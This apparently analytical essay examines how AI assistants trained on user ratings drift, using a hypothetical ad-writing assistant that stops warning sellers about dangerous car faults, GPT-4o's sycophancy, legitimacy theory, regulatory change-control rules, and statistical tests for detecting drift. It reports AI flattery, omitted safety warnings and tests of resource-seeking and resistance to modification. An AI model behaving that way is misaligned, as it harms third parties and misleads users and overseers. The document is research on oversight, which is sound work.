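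If somebody proposed the test and somebody else turned it down, however, that was a decision not to act. If the proposal also explained the danger, the case is closer to "foreseen and accepted". Outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone proposed a test or what the proposal said. OpenAI says that its staff had discussed sycophancy, but not whether anyone had asked for a launch test. It has since promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for stopping the launch. If it keeps that promise, it will be easier to establish who knew what.

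### How a published warning changes the grade

Once somebody publishes evidence that a kind of training has a particular side effect, a competent developer who uses that training can be expected to know about the effect and test for it. Failing to do so may then be negligent, even if it was excusable before.

A single drift can therefore fall into two grades. In the earlier calculation where each round uses the latest model as its reference, omissions rise from 5% to 15% by round four and reach 96% by round twenty. If researchers publish the first evidence of disappearing warnings after round four, the company may fairly say that it had no reason to look before then. If it still doesn't look, it can't say the same about the later rise of 81 percentage points.

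The warning about flattery came before the harm. Williams and colleagues published their simulations in 2024, and OpenAI added its thumbs-up signal the following spring. It is unknown whether anyone at OpenAI had read the study, but the "should have known" standard doesn't depend on that. OpenAI's account of the episode then became a warning to other companies, and Nie and colleagues at Meta referred to the episode in their report.

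How much a warning matters depends on how specific it is. "Training can have unexpected effects" is true of every model and doesn't help an engineer decide what to test. If a warning that general were enough, every effect would count as foreseeable. But a company also can't insist on a paper about the exact case, such as cars with failing brakes. It's fair to require that a warning identify a cause and a kind of behaviour closely enough for an engineer to write a test.

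By that standard, the warning example is foreseeable today. Williams and colleagues' models learned from user feedback to leave out the consequences of harmful plans, including plans that would hurt other people. An engineer who had read this could write a hundred requests that involve danger to someone other than the user and count how many answers mention the danger.

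## Do standards for legitimate change apply when nobody decided?

A company may be at fault for failing to test whether its model leaves out warnings, but this doesn't settle whether the change itself is illegitimate. If nobody decided to make the change, there may be no decision to judge.

### How people judge a deliberate revision

Suppose the company in the warning example openly decides that its assistant should stop telling sellers about dangers to their buyers. Critics could hold that revision to six standards.

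| Standard | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Authority | The people responsible for the assistant's safety rules approve the revision |
| Stated reasons | The company explains why it thinks sellers don't need the warning |
| Prior notice | It announces the revision a month before the assistant changes |
| A voice for those affected | It asks buyers and road-safety groups for their views, as well as sellers |
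| A way to contest it | Anyone can file an objection with a panel that has the power to block the revision |
| Reversibility | The company keeps the old version and can restore it |

A revision could meet all six standards and still be a bad idea, and one that does some good could fail most of them, as when an engineer secretly corrects a dangerous rule.

Several of these standards come up in work on automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who stays in jail before trial. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, separate the question of who is entitled to hold power from how the holder uses it and for what ends. Standards such as notice, a chance to comment and a way to contest a decision concern how someone uses power. In Stone and Mittelstadt's view, meeting them can't replace entitlement. Being a better investor than your friend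 and having their interests at heart doesn't entitle you to run their finances. By the same reasoning, a company that consulted everyone before dropping the warning would still have to explain why it was entitled to make that choice.

### The argument that the standards cannot apply

Someone who thinks that these standards have no bearing on drift could argue as follows:

- Judgments of legitimacy are about exercises of authority.
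- Nobody exercises authority without making a decision.
- Drift contains no decision to change the system's norms.
- Drift is therefore neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

The argument has some appeal. If a storm blows down a sign that warns walkers about a crumbling cliff, the walkers are in more danger and the council ought to replace the sign, but nobody has abused their power.

If drift can't be legitimate, the company can't defend the missing warnings by pointing out that users liked the new version or that it passed the usual release process.

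The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The claim that drift involves no decision is true only in the narrow sense that nobody decided sellers should stop hearing about the danger to their buyers. People decide to train on ratings and to release each version, and the six standards apply to those decisions in the normal way.

A critic might reply that the company decided this silently, by letting it happen. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a similar idea, the tacit order, in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He thinks the idea applies to simple cases, such as a general who deliberately doesn't interfere with his subordinates' orders, but not to the complexities of a modern legal system. A company is in much the same position as the general if it sees omissions reach 15% and leaves its training alone, but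 not if it has never counted omissions, because it can't deliberately allow something it doesn't know about.

Even if nobody decided, that would be only an excuse, not a justification. Hart distinguishes the two in *Justice and Morality*, another chapter of the same book. Someone who has to kill in self-defence has a justification, whereas someone who kills by accident, despite taking every care, has only an excuse, and the death is still something to deplore. The company's staff may deserve less blame because nobody chose to drop the warnings, but that is no reason to accept that buyers go without them.

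### Do judgments of legitimacy need an act of authority?

One account of how people's values change treats legitimacy as a feature of the process that produces a change, so questions of legitimacy can arise even when nobody exercises authority. Legitimacy depends mostly on how far the person directs that process and whether they can still slow it down, stop it or redirect it. The account compares three people who come to love jazz.

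Daniel finds jazz so boring that he falls asleep at a concert. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he appreciates the music. He could have given up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so her love of jazz can't be what is wrong with Elsa's change.

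Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video platform shows each user, starts offering them videos about it. Within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about jazz. On this account, the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley didn't set out to explore anything, the platform's choices probably serve its revenue more than Finley's development, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and reconsider. But this is still much milder than what the cult did to Elsa.

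Finley's case is the closest of the three to drift. These doubts about the process make sense even if nobody wanted Finley to love jazz, which suggests that people can judge whether a change is legitimate without finding anyone who ordered it.

A defender of the original argument could answer that the platform's owners do exercise power over Finley, because they built the recommender and decided what it should maximise. But the company in the warning example also built its training process and decided what to reward. If the owners' choices make Finley's change an exercise of authority, the company's choices should make drift one too.

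The defender could also reserve the word "legitimate" for governments and other authorities, and say that Finley's change merely lacks autonomy. That reply is consistent, but it makes the disagreement largely about words, since a person can still object to the process behind a change without calling it illegitimate.

The account has two difficulties. Someone might sensibly choose a process they can't safely stop halfway, such as crossing a rope bridge where pausing is dangerous, so being able to change course at every moment can't be strictly necessary, at least if the person knowingly gave up that ability beforehand. The account would also rule out some changes with very good results, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone on Earth peaceful. Neither difficulty helps the company much, since the buyer of the car never agreed to give up anything and doesn't benefit from the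 missing warning.

The account concerns human values, so applying it to an AI system needs further argument. Daniel's change seems acceptable largely because Daniel directed it, but nobody has shown that an assistant has a similar claim to direct changes in its own norms. The standard that someone must be able to correct course is easier to apply to an AI system if that ability belongs to the people who depend on the norm. In the warning example, nobody can correct course because the company, the sellers and the buyer are all unaware of the change. In this respect the drift is worse than Finley's case, because Finley can at least notice three weeks of jazz videos.

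The account may also apply directly to some users. If the assistant has changed what a car dealer considers a reasonable safety remark, his case is much like Finley's.

### Customs that nobody enacted

The claim that authority always needs a decision also fits poorly with custom. Hart imagines a society without a legislature, courts or officials, whose rules can change only slowly. Conduct that was once optional becomes usual and then obligatory. Rules decay when people begin to tolerate breaches they once punished severely and eventually stop noticing them. To change its rules on purpose, the society would need what Hart calls a rule of change, which gives a person or body the power to add or remove rules.

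A customary rule can legitimately lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose shopkeepers in a village used to let farmers pay after the harvest, but the practice died out over forty years. A farmer today can't demand credit on the grounds that nobody voted to end the old rule.

According to Hart, morals and traditions can't be changed by decree. He tells a story about the headmaster of a new English school who announced that, from the start of the next term, it would be a tradition for senior boys to wear a certain dress. The story is funny because announcing a tradition doesn't create one. Laws can still cause traditions to appear or fade. Compulsory military service, for example, may create a tradition that outlasts the law. A valid statute certainly changes the law, but its effect on morals is always open to doubt.

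An AI system's norms, like morals, can't be changed just by announcing new ones. A company can rewrite its published rules in an afternoon, but the assistant's behavior changes only if something such as further training changes it, and the training may fail or have other effects. Changes the company wants and changes nobody chose both happen this way, so an engineer who examined only the finished model might be unable to tell a deliberate revision from drift.

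The warning in the example also seems to fade the way a custom does. An omission that would have alarmed the engineers at release comes to be seen as normal variation, and later nobody remarks on it.

But a custom gets its standing from the people who live by it, and the comparison is weak on this point. Hart describes an observer who has watched a traffic signal long enough to predict that cars will probably stop when it turns red. The drivers see the red light as a reason to stop, a perspective Hart calls the internal point of view. He thinks a society can live by unofficial rules alone only if most of its members share this perspective and the society is small, close-knit and in a stable environment.

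Almost nobody in the warning example accepts the norm as a standard for their own conduct. Sellers receive the warnings but don't give them. Engineers who track the omission rate on a dashboard are in the position of Hart's observer. The assistant gives the warnings, but this shows only that it regularly does so, not that it accepts warning people as a standard. The buyer, whose safety is at stake, has no part in the practice.

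One could object that customs often affect outsiders. If car dealers customarily say nothing about faults, buyers suffer from a custom they don't practise. Hart recognises that a society's accepted morality may protect only its own members, or only some of them, and leave a class of slaves at their masters' mercy. Critics can condemn such a morality even though nobody decided on it. In Hart's view, their criticism assumes that social arrangements shouldn't rest on false beliefs and that protection from harm should extend at least to everyone able and willing to observe the same restraints. A drift that leaves buyers unprotected is open to the same criticism, so comparing it to custom does little to defend it.

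The comparison also depends on whether the company had written the norm down. Hart points out that a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, even if everyone considers it unimportant, whereas a moral rule stops being part of a society's morality once nobody cares about it. If the company's published rules require the assistant to mention serious dangers to other people, an assistant that stops giving those warnings is breaking a rule that is still in force. If warning sellers was only a habit that training happened to produce, it can fade as a custom does, without any rule to show that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec required the assistant not to flatter users, which made it easy to describe GPT-4o's flattery as a fault.

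### Who is entitled to have this power?

People can hold power over others without using it. A landlord who controls the heating has power over his tenants even in months when he never adjusts it. Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to make decisions that affect other people's interests without needing anyone else's agreement. Legitimacy depends on the relation between those who have this ability and those subject to it. A company can therefore owe people an account of its power over them even when it isn't paying attention to what its training does.

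Stone and Mittelstadt add that a power relation needs new justification if the parties or the power changes. Their example is COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risks of releasing defendants before trial. It gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state, and made judges' decisions more complex and harder to follow. An assistant that drafts advertisements for millions of sellers likewise gives its developer some influence over what people learn before they buy a car.

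The parallel isn't exact, because COMPAS assessed defendants, while an assistant that writes an advertisement makes no decision about the buyer. Stone and Mittelstadt also assume that powers legitimate under existing law need no further justification, so the company could reply that its ordinary freedom to design a product covers its choices about warnings.

If the company does need a justification, Stone and Mittelstadt consider consent, public reason and democratic authorisation as possible sources. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, but many automated systems are too opaque for people to know what they are agreeing to, and people often have no reasonable way to avoid them. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimise low-stakes systems at best. The buyer hasn't consented, and the stakes are high when brakes fail.

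The company might say that its users, at least, consented through their ratings. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, holds that people consent only if they do so intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily. His example of tacit consent is a board meeting where the chairman proposes a new time for the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. The members' silence counts because they know that he is asking for their consent and how long they have to object, and they can object easily and without suffering badly for it. Users who never rate an answer could also complain easily, but nobody has told them that a change is being considered or how long they have to object. A thumbs up isn't consent either, because Simmons distinguishes approving of something from consenting, which gives somebody else a right. A seller who gives his advertisement a thumbs up has expressed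 only approval. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows actions as well as silence to count as tacit consent, but it too requires a clear choice without coercion. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends a version that treats the absence of active dissent as tacit consent. This might support the company's claim about its users, but it hardly helps with the buyer, who can't dissent from a change he has never heard of.

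Even if high ratings show that people accept what the company is doing, Stone and Mittelstadt warn against treating acceptance as legitimacy, because the public can be wrong about whether someone deserves their power. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. People also question an institution less as they come to rely on it every day, so a widely used assistant might keep the public's trust even if it didn't deserve it.

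Under the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, the basic rules behind any use of power must rest on reasons that no reasonable person would reject. This could apply to drift, because people can ask whether anyone could justify the missing warning to the buyer, however it went missing. But Stone and Mittelstadt think that public reason can settle only fairly basic questions. For instance, reasonable people disagree about how to balance the harm of detaining defendants who wouldn't have reoffended against the harm of releasing some who will. Reasonable people could probably agree that an assistant shouldn't help to hide a fault that may kill someone, but they would disagree about worn tyres or a noisy clutch. The company could therefore use public reason to reject an assistant that almost never mentions lethal faults, but not to decide exactly when an assistant should warn.

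Democratic authorisation is meant to give people equal influence over the rules they live under. Legislatures and regulators already set conditions for insurers, who then work out individual premiums. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest a similar division of labour for automated systems, so the public wouldn't have to vote on training methods. They think an imperfect process can still provide some legitimacy, even though real democracies fall short of equal influence. In the later journal version, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2025), they again find this approach more promising and more widely applicable than consent or public reason.

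User ratings are less democratic than they may look, because the many people who take part don't have equal influence. A dealer who rates fifty advertisements has fifty times the influence of a private seller who rates one, and a buyer has no influence over the advertisement that misleads him. Authorisation by law could apply to drift, though. If a law allowed a company to train on feedback only within certain limits, a change beyond those limits would exceed the company's powers even if nobody intended it.

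### The six standards without a decision

The argument that the standards can't apply is therefore too sweeping. Authority and stated reasons depend on a decision, and prior notice depends on somebody knowing about the change in advance, but the other three standards require neither.

The **authority** standard applies even though nobody claimed the right to drop the warnings, because people still act when they release each update. Suppose the company lets its style team release any update that affects only the assistant's tone, while a separate board must approve changes to safety rules. If the assistant omits the warning from half of the relevant answers after the tenth update, the style team has exceeded its authority, even if it didn't know the update would have this effect. In the same way, a clerk who unknowingly signs a contract above his spending limit has exceeded his authority.

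**Stated reasons** depend even more strictly on a decision. Engineers may be able to explain how training removed the warnings, but that explanation is not a reason why buyers should go without them. Managers who discover the change could think of a justification, but it would be for a new decision to keep the change.

**Prior notice** can be given of a change that nobody chose, as weather services do with storms, but only if someone sees the change coming. The company can't announce when sellers will stop hearing about the brakes if it doesn't know that they will. It could announce in general terms that training on ratings may affect what the assistant warns people about. That would be honest, but it would give a buyer little reason to pay a mechanic to inspect the car, as he might if he knew that sellers' assistants had stopped mentioning dangerous faults.

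**A voice for those affected** is possible even if nobody asks them about the change. Hart argues that a legislature may favour one group over another, but that its choice is partisan and unjust unless it has first considered the interests of every part of the community. Training on feedback also favours some interests over others, so critics can ask whose reactions it used. In the warning example, buyers gave no feedback on sellers' advertisements in any of the twenty rounds. The company would have come much closer to meeting this standard if it had also asked a panel of buyers to rate those advertisements and given their ratings real weight, even if nobody ever discussed warnings. Sellers' ratings might still have prevailed, because giving buyers a voice doesn't guarantee them the result they want.

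**A way to contest the change** requires only a harm that somebody can point to and a person or body with the power to respond. A driver who damages a wheel in a pothole can complain to the road authority, although nobody decided to create the pothole. A buyer could likewise complain about a missing warning if he knew that an assistant had written the advertisement and that it used to warn sellers. He knows neither, so he has no practical way to contest the change.

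**Reversibility** is a property of the change itself, so this standard applies whether or not anyone decided on the change. A company that has kept its old checkpoints can usually restore one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a company is likely to lose more by reversing a slow drift than by undoing one bad update, because going back to the release version after twenty rounds would also discard everything else the assistant had gained. Restoring the warning also wouldn't help people who have already bought cars with failing brakes.

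## What could make an undecided change acceptable?

People may have good reason to keep a change that nobody had the right to make. If a clerk signs a contract above his spending limit, his employer can look at the terms and decide to honour it. Drift fails several of the six standards for a rightful change, but there are four proposals for dealing with it. Someone with the authority could set limits on the change in advance or approve it afterwards. The company could restore the old norms unless somebody openly adopts the new ones. Or people could ignore where the new norms came from and judge only whether they are better.

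### Limits set in advance

The people responsible for an assistant's safety rules could approve a training process and a range within which the assistant's norms may move. Nobody would choose any particular change within that range, but those people would have considered the possibility of such changes and accepted it. Similarly, a tenant whose lease allows rent rises of up to 3% a year can't complain that nobody consulted him about a rise of 2%.

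European and American regulators already treat some learning systems this way. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment, and must repeat the procedure after a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, a system counts as new if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of businesses complains that the formal definition, in Article 3(23), is vague.

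The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. According to the recital, the assessment must also have covered the change.

These rules have little practical effect so far. The definitions have applied since February 2025 and Article 43 since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements that an assessment would check, including Article 15(4) on feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. An assistant that writes car advertisements would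 probably not count as high-risk, so the Act is only a model for the warning example.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed model for medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers submit a plan with three parts:

- a description of the changes they intend to make
- the methods by which they will develop, test and introduce each change
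- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance isn't binding, but according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), manufacturers must carry out the changes exactly as the approved plan prescribes, and anything outside it still requires a new submission.

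Two details of the FDA's approach would help against drift. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that manufacturers have to assess planned changes cumulatively as well as individually. Under a similar rule, an assistant's developer couldn't approve twenty small increases in missing warnings by judging each one alone. In the 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA also asks for methods that keep a device safe and effective for all the populations meant to use it. A similar condition for assistants would cover one that drops its warnings only for a small group of users.

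The FDA gives approval as an outside reviewer, whereas Article 43 lets the providers of most systems for the listed sensitive uses assess themselves. A company that sets its own limits has at least made a decision that other people can criticise, but it hasn't shown that it is entitled to decide how much danger strangers should bear.

### Why moral conduct is hard to put in a range

The FDA's examples include software that examines skin lesions. Its manufacturer could promise that every update will catch at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed set of images and raise a false alarm on at most 20% of the harmless lesions. Biopsies establish which images show cancer, and everybody agrees that missing more cancers is worse.

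No test comparable to a biopsy can establish whether an advertisement needed a warning, and people disagree about whether the less serious faults need one. An assistant that warned every seller about everything would be useless, so the acceptable range of warnings needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

A single percentage also doesn't show which warnings are missing. Suppose 1,000 sellers each describe a fault, and 100 of those faults could kill somebody. A limit of 10% allows 100 answers without a warning, so the assistant could omit every warning about a lethal fault and still meet the limit.

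The company could solve this by setting separate limits, perhaps 1% for lethal faults and 30% for minor ones, but an assistant has far more norms than anyone can list. Unlike the skin software, which does one job, the assistant might also stop telling a user who wants to sell a house that a sister owns half of it, and a limit on car warnings wouldn't cover that. Explicit limits may even make such changes harder to notice, because people pay most attention to what they count, just as a school judged on exam results can overlook whether its pupils are curious.

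One answer is to limit how far the model moves overall as well, for instance by capping its KL divergence from the release version, averaged over all requests. This requires no list of norms, but it gives little protection to norms that rarely come up. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves a plan that would endanger somebody else, and the assistant goes from omitting a warning in 5% of those cases to omitting it in 51%. If nothing else changes, the divergence on those requests is about 0.86 (using natural logarithms), but the average over all requests is less than 0.001. If the share of all answers that begin with a greeting rose from 5% to 51% instead, the average would be a thousand times larger. A cap tight enough to protect the warning would therefore rule out almost any change in style.

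Limits set in advance can work for dangers that someone has foreseen and can describe fairly precisely, but they can't authorise changes in norms that nobody foresaw, which drift often produces.

### Approval after the fact

Ratification is the later approval of a change that was made without authorisation. An employer can ratify a contract that a clerk signed without authority, but this means little if the employer hasn't seen the terms or has no way to refuse. Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary, and the same conditions make sense for a manager who approves value drift.

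That manager would have to know how far the norm has moved since release, in what kinds of cases, why, and who could be harmed. A manager told only that the new version has fewer caveats and higher ratings would know almost none of this. The manager also has to be free to say no, which is hard if the company has already deleted the old checkpoints and promised the new version to its largest customers.

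A well-informed manager who is free to refuse may still be a poor judge, because the drift may have changed the manager's own standards. Someone who has used the assistant daily for a year has read hundreds of answers without warnings and may no longer expect any. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, familiarity makes the public question an institution less, and it could have the same effect on the institution's own employees. Nobody has shown that this happens to the staff of AI companies. If it does, ratification is seriously flawed, because managers might approve almost any change that happened slowly enough.

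The company can reduce this danger by recording its standards early. At release, it could ask the people who will later judge any changes to say how many missing warnings they would accept for each kind of fault. It could also include judges who have never used the assistant and some who represent people in the buyer's position.

If the judges later give a different answer, the drift may have corrupted them, but they may also have changed their minds for good reasons. One check is to ask whether their reason would have convinced them at release if they had known the same facts. "Every buyer now gets an independent inspection report" might well have convinced them, but "We're used to it" would not have.

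If changes could always be ratified afterward, companies would have less reason to ask for permission in advance. An approving manager should therefore ask separately whether the company should keep the change and whether it was at fault for failing to look for it, since the answer to both can be yes.

### Restoring the old norm by default

When a company discovers drift and can't agree on what to do, the changed model usually stays in use. Under a policy of reversal by default, the old norm returns unless someone with the authority to adopt the new one does so openly and gives reasons. If the new norm stays, critics then know who chose it and why.

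The EU and FDA rules partly follow this logic, since a changed product doesn't automatically keep its old permission. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, and a medical device may need a new submission after an unplanned change. But these rules don't require the company to restore the old version, and doing so can be harmful. Suppose the same ten rounds that removed the warnings also taught the assistant to recognise more signs of a stroke. Going back to the release version would make car buyers safer, but some stroke patients would call an ambulance too late.

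This is a strong objection to restoring an old model, but the company may be able to restore the norm alone. By the earlier formula, a single round in which answers with the warning earned a net advantage of 3β would undo ten rounds of drift and bring omissions from 51% back to 5%. The smaller correction that cancels users' preference would then keep omissions at 5%. Training this strong could have side effects, and both corrections need a reliable way to detect missing warnings. Even so, the company would probably lose much less than if it gave up ten rounds of improvements.

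When engineers can't separate the norm from the improvements, the default should depend on which mistake is worse and harder to undo. If a company wrongly restores a warning, it annoys some users until it corrects the mistake, but if it wrongly leaves the warning out, somebody may die before then.

### Judging only the result

Suppose a hospital accidentally orders medicine labels in larger print, and its nurses then make fewer mistakes. Nobody would go back to the small print just because the change was an accident. Someone could similarly argue that if an assistant's new norms are better than its old ones, it doesn't matter that nobody chose them.

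Some philosophers hold a similar view of power in general. As Stone and Mittelstadt describe it, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. Stone and Mittelstadt disagree, and one of their examples is the law against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was a good enough reason to let the regime enforce that law, but it didn't make the regime legitimate.

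By analogy, a good result can justify keeping a new norm even if the company had no right to let users' ratings shape it. This limits the proposal but doesn't refute it, because a manager who only wants to know whether to keep the change can accept that whether the company had the right to make it is a separate problem.

That manager has a harder time finding out whether the new norm is better. The hospital can count its nurses' mistakes, but nobody counts the crashes that a warning would have prevented. The company's data is mostly ratings, which helped cause the change and don't come from buyers.

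With so little direct evidence about whether a change is good, it helps to know where the change came from. There is some reason to expect that a norm improved if it changed after six months of discussion with road-safety experts, and much less reason to expect an improvement for anyone but sellers if it changed because sellers pressed thumbs up. People who think origins don't matter in themselves should therefore still want to know them, unless they have good direct evidence about the result.

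Even a good result may not last, because the training continues. Suppose an assistant gives too many warnings, and by its fifth version drift has removed the most pointless ones. A reviewer might reasonably call that version an improvement. But the same pressure acts on later versions, and will start to remove warnings that people need.

### Was the baseline any better?

The old norm may not have been legitimate in the first place, even if people speak of restoring it. In the warning example, the assistant omitted 5% of warnings at release. A board may have considered and approved that figure. More likely, it resulted from the annotators' tastes and the examples that happened to be in the training data, and nobody chose it, just as nobody chose the later 51%. A test version three months before release might have omitted only 2%, in which case the release model had already drifted.

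The release version of a model can serve as a baseline for measuring change even if its norms were accidental, because it only needs to stay fixed. Restoring an old norm, however, requires a reason to prefer it to the new one. If neither norm is better justified, going back to the release version only replaces one accidental norm with another.

The company can avoid part of this problem by having its starting point approved. According to FDA slides, a predetermined plan may cover later changes to a device if the device remains safe and effective without them, so the version on sale must be acceptable as it is. An AI company could likewise ask the people responsible for its safety rules to approve the assistant's most important norms at release. Those norms would then have a better claim to acceptance than whatever training later produced, though this approval wouldn't cover the many norms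 that nobody had listed.

Drift can also be an improvement. Meta wanted its chat characters to refuse fewer harmless requests, but another company's assistant could improve in the same way by accident. Under a strict rule that undecided changes must be reversed, the assistant would go back to refusing harmless requests until somebody approved the improvement.

Needless refusals and missing warnings harm different people. When an assistant refuses a harmless request, it lets down the user, who can press thumbs down. If ratings led to fewer of these refusals, that is fairly good evidence that the change helped the people it affected. A missing warning can harm the car's buyer, who doesn't rate the response, so ratings that led to fewer warnings are not evidence that the change helped the buyer. Some refusals also protect other people, and users may dislike those just as much. Before keeping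 a change that reduced refusals, the company would have to check that the lost refusals were needless.

A rule that permanently protected the norms an assistant had at release would also preserve their mistakes. People's moral views sometimes improve, and an assistant that could never adopt those improvements would be a burden to its users. Reversing undecided changes by default is reasonable only if there is a practical way to adopt a better norm, with a known person to ask and an answer within weeks.

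### The warning at round ten

Suppose the company discovers at round ten that 51% of relevant answers omit the warning.

If the company had set a 10% limit on omissions at release, the first two rounds would have stayed within it. The third, at 11.5%, would have exceeded it, and every later release would have been unauthorised whether or not anyone noticed. If the company never set a limit, this proposal can't help it now, because setting one of 55% after the discovery would amount to ratifying the change.

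A board with authority over the safety rules could ratify the change, but it should compare the 51% with the 5% at release, because comparing it with the previous version's 44% makes the latest rise look modest. The board might find good reasons to drop warnings about scratched bumpers, but it is hard to think of a reason that would have convinced the same board at release to let half of all sellers with failing brakes go unwarned.

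Reversing the change by default would restore the warnings while the board deliberates. Suppose 10,000 sellers a month describe a dangerous fault. Omissions have risen by 46 percentage points, so each month 4,600 more of these sellers get no warning. If a warning would have led only one in a hundred of them to tell the buyer, keeping the changed model in use during a three-month review would leave 138 buyers unaware of a danger. The drawback of restoring the warnings during the review is that some sellers would have to read a sentence they dislike.

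Someone who judges only by results could argue that losing the warnings does no harm because sellers ignore them anyway. That may be true, and the company could check by asking sellers who received a warning what they told their buyers. Until it has such evidence, the only result it knows of is that sellers like the advertisements slightly better. In the earlier calculation, another ten rounds of the same training would also raise omissions to 96%.

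In this example, the best course is to restore the warnings about dangerous faults immediately and let the board adopt a different norm if someone can show that buyers would be no worse off. The baseline problem doesn't weaken this conclusion much. The 5% may have been an accident, but the reason to warn a seller about failing brakes is that somebody could die, and that reason would be just as good if the release version had never given a warning.

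## How can a shift in norms be measured between versions?

Restoring the warnings at round ten would protect later buyers, but a company that had counted missing warnings from the start could have acted at round four. Counting is fairly simple if the company knows which norm to watch, but shifts that nobody listed in advance need other methods. Even a company that counts the right thing can miss the drift if it compares the wrong versions or collects too few answers.

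### Which version to compare with

Suppose the company tests every new version on the same set of requests that involve danger to somebody else. It measures how often the answers omit the warning and blocks the release if that rate has risen by more than 8 percentage points. The rates here are the ones calculated earlier for training that uses the latest model as its reference.

| Round | Omission rate | Rise since the previous version | Rise since release |
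|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 8.8% | 2.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 11.5% | 2.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 4 | 14.9% | 3.4 points | 9.9 points |
| 10 | 51.4% | 7.5 points | 46.4 points |

If this gate compares each version with the previous one, all twenty versions pass, because no round raises the omission rate by more than about 7.5 points. The last version nevertheless omits the warning 96% of the time. If the gate compares each version with the release version, it fires at round four.

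A stricter limit on the change since the previous version would help only if the company could measure small changes reliably. With 140 answers from each version, a limit of one point would block about a third of new versions even if nothing had changed, because of chance differences between the samples. Engineers who saw that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them.

Comparing with the release version has a drawback too, because it also counts deliberate changes. If the board decides that sellers no longer need warnings about scratched bumpers, the company has to update the baseline for those requests. It should update the baseline only for changes the board has approved, because updating it with every release would be the same as comparing each version with the previous one.

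### How many answers a test needs

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a small rise may be due to chance. A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent answers needed from each version to detect a change from a rate p to a rate q:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The test should detect a real change of this size 80% of the time, and it should report a change in only 5% of cases where there is none. Detecting the first round of drift, from 5% to 6.6%, takes about 3,200 answers from each version. Detecting the first four rounds together, from 5% to 15%, takes only about 140. Comparing with the release version therefore also requires far fewer answers, as long as the company can wait for the change to build up.

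The company could detect the change earlier by testing requests about less obvious dangers, where the release version might omit the warning half the time. The same small advantage for omission would then raise that rate from 50% to 57% in one round, and about 700 answers from each version would be enough to detect the increase. But these requests would involve less serious faults than failing brakes, and training might affect the two kinds of request differently.

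The formula assumes independent answers, and answers to the same question aren't independent. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, collected 250 answers on each topic, five to each of 50 questions. If one question is unusually sensitive to a change in training, all five of its answers are affected. Kaplan found that overlap between different wordings of a question could triple the variance of a comparison. With triple the variance, detecting the first round would take about 9,600 answers instead of 3,200.

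Measuring very rare behaviour takes many answers. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. He notes that some published studies of harmful behaviour report rates this low, and that one widely used test has only eight questions.

### Kaplan's instrument

Before trusting a scale, laboratories weigh the same object twice to see whether the readings agree, and they weigh objects of known mass. Kaplan applied this approach to two small models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which can't.

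Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model declines chances to gain more resources or access than its task needs. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A separate model wrote six versions of each question so that a result would not depend on one wording. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Another language model classified each answer as aligned or not.

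To see how much the results vary by chance, Kaplan had every model answer every question twice. The true difference between two samples from the same model is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The two self-interest results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the difference was statistically significant in only two, which is what chance would produce.

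He then created drift of known strength by training the models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice (the "dose") from none to all. He compared each model with one trained on only correct answers to the same questions, because further training can change a model even if its content is harmless. After training on correct advice alone, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and the rate for Qwen with its reasoning off fell by 31 points.

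A company could use the same design to find out whether user feedback caused a change. It would train two versions from the same checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but leave the thumbs-up reward out of one. If omissions rose to 15% in both versions, the ratings probably didn't cause the increase. Such a comparison could have shown how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

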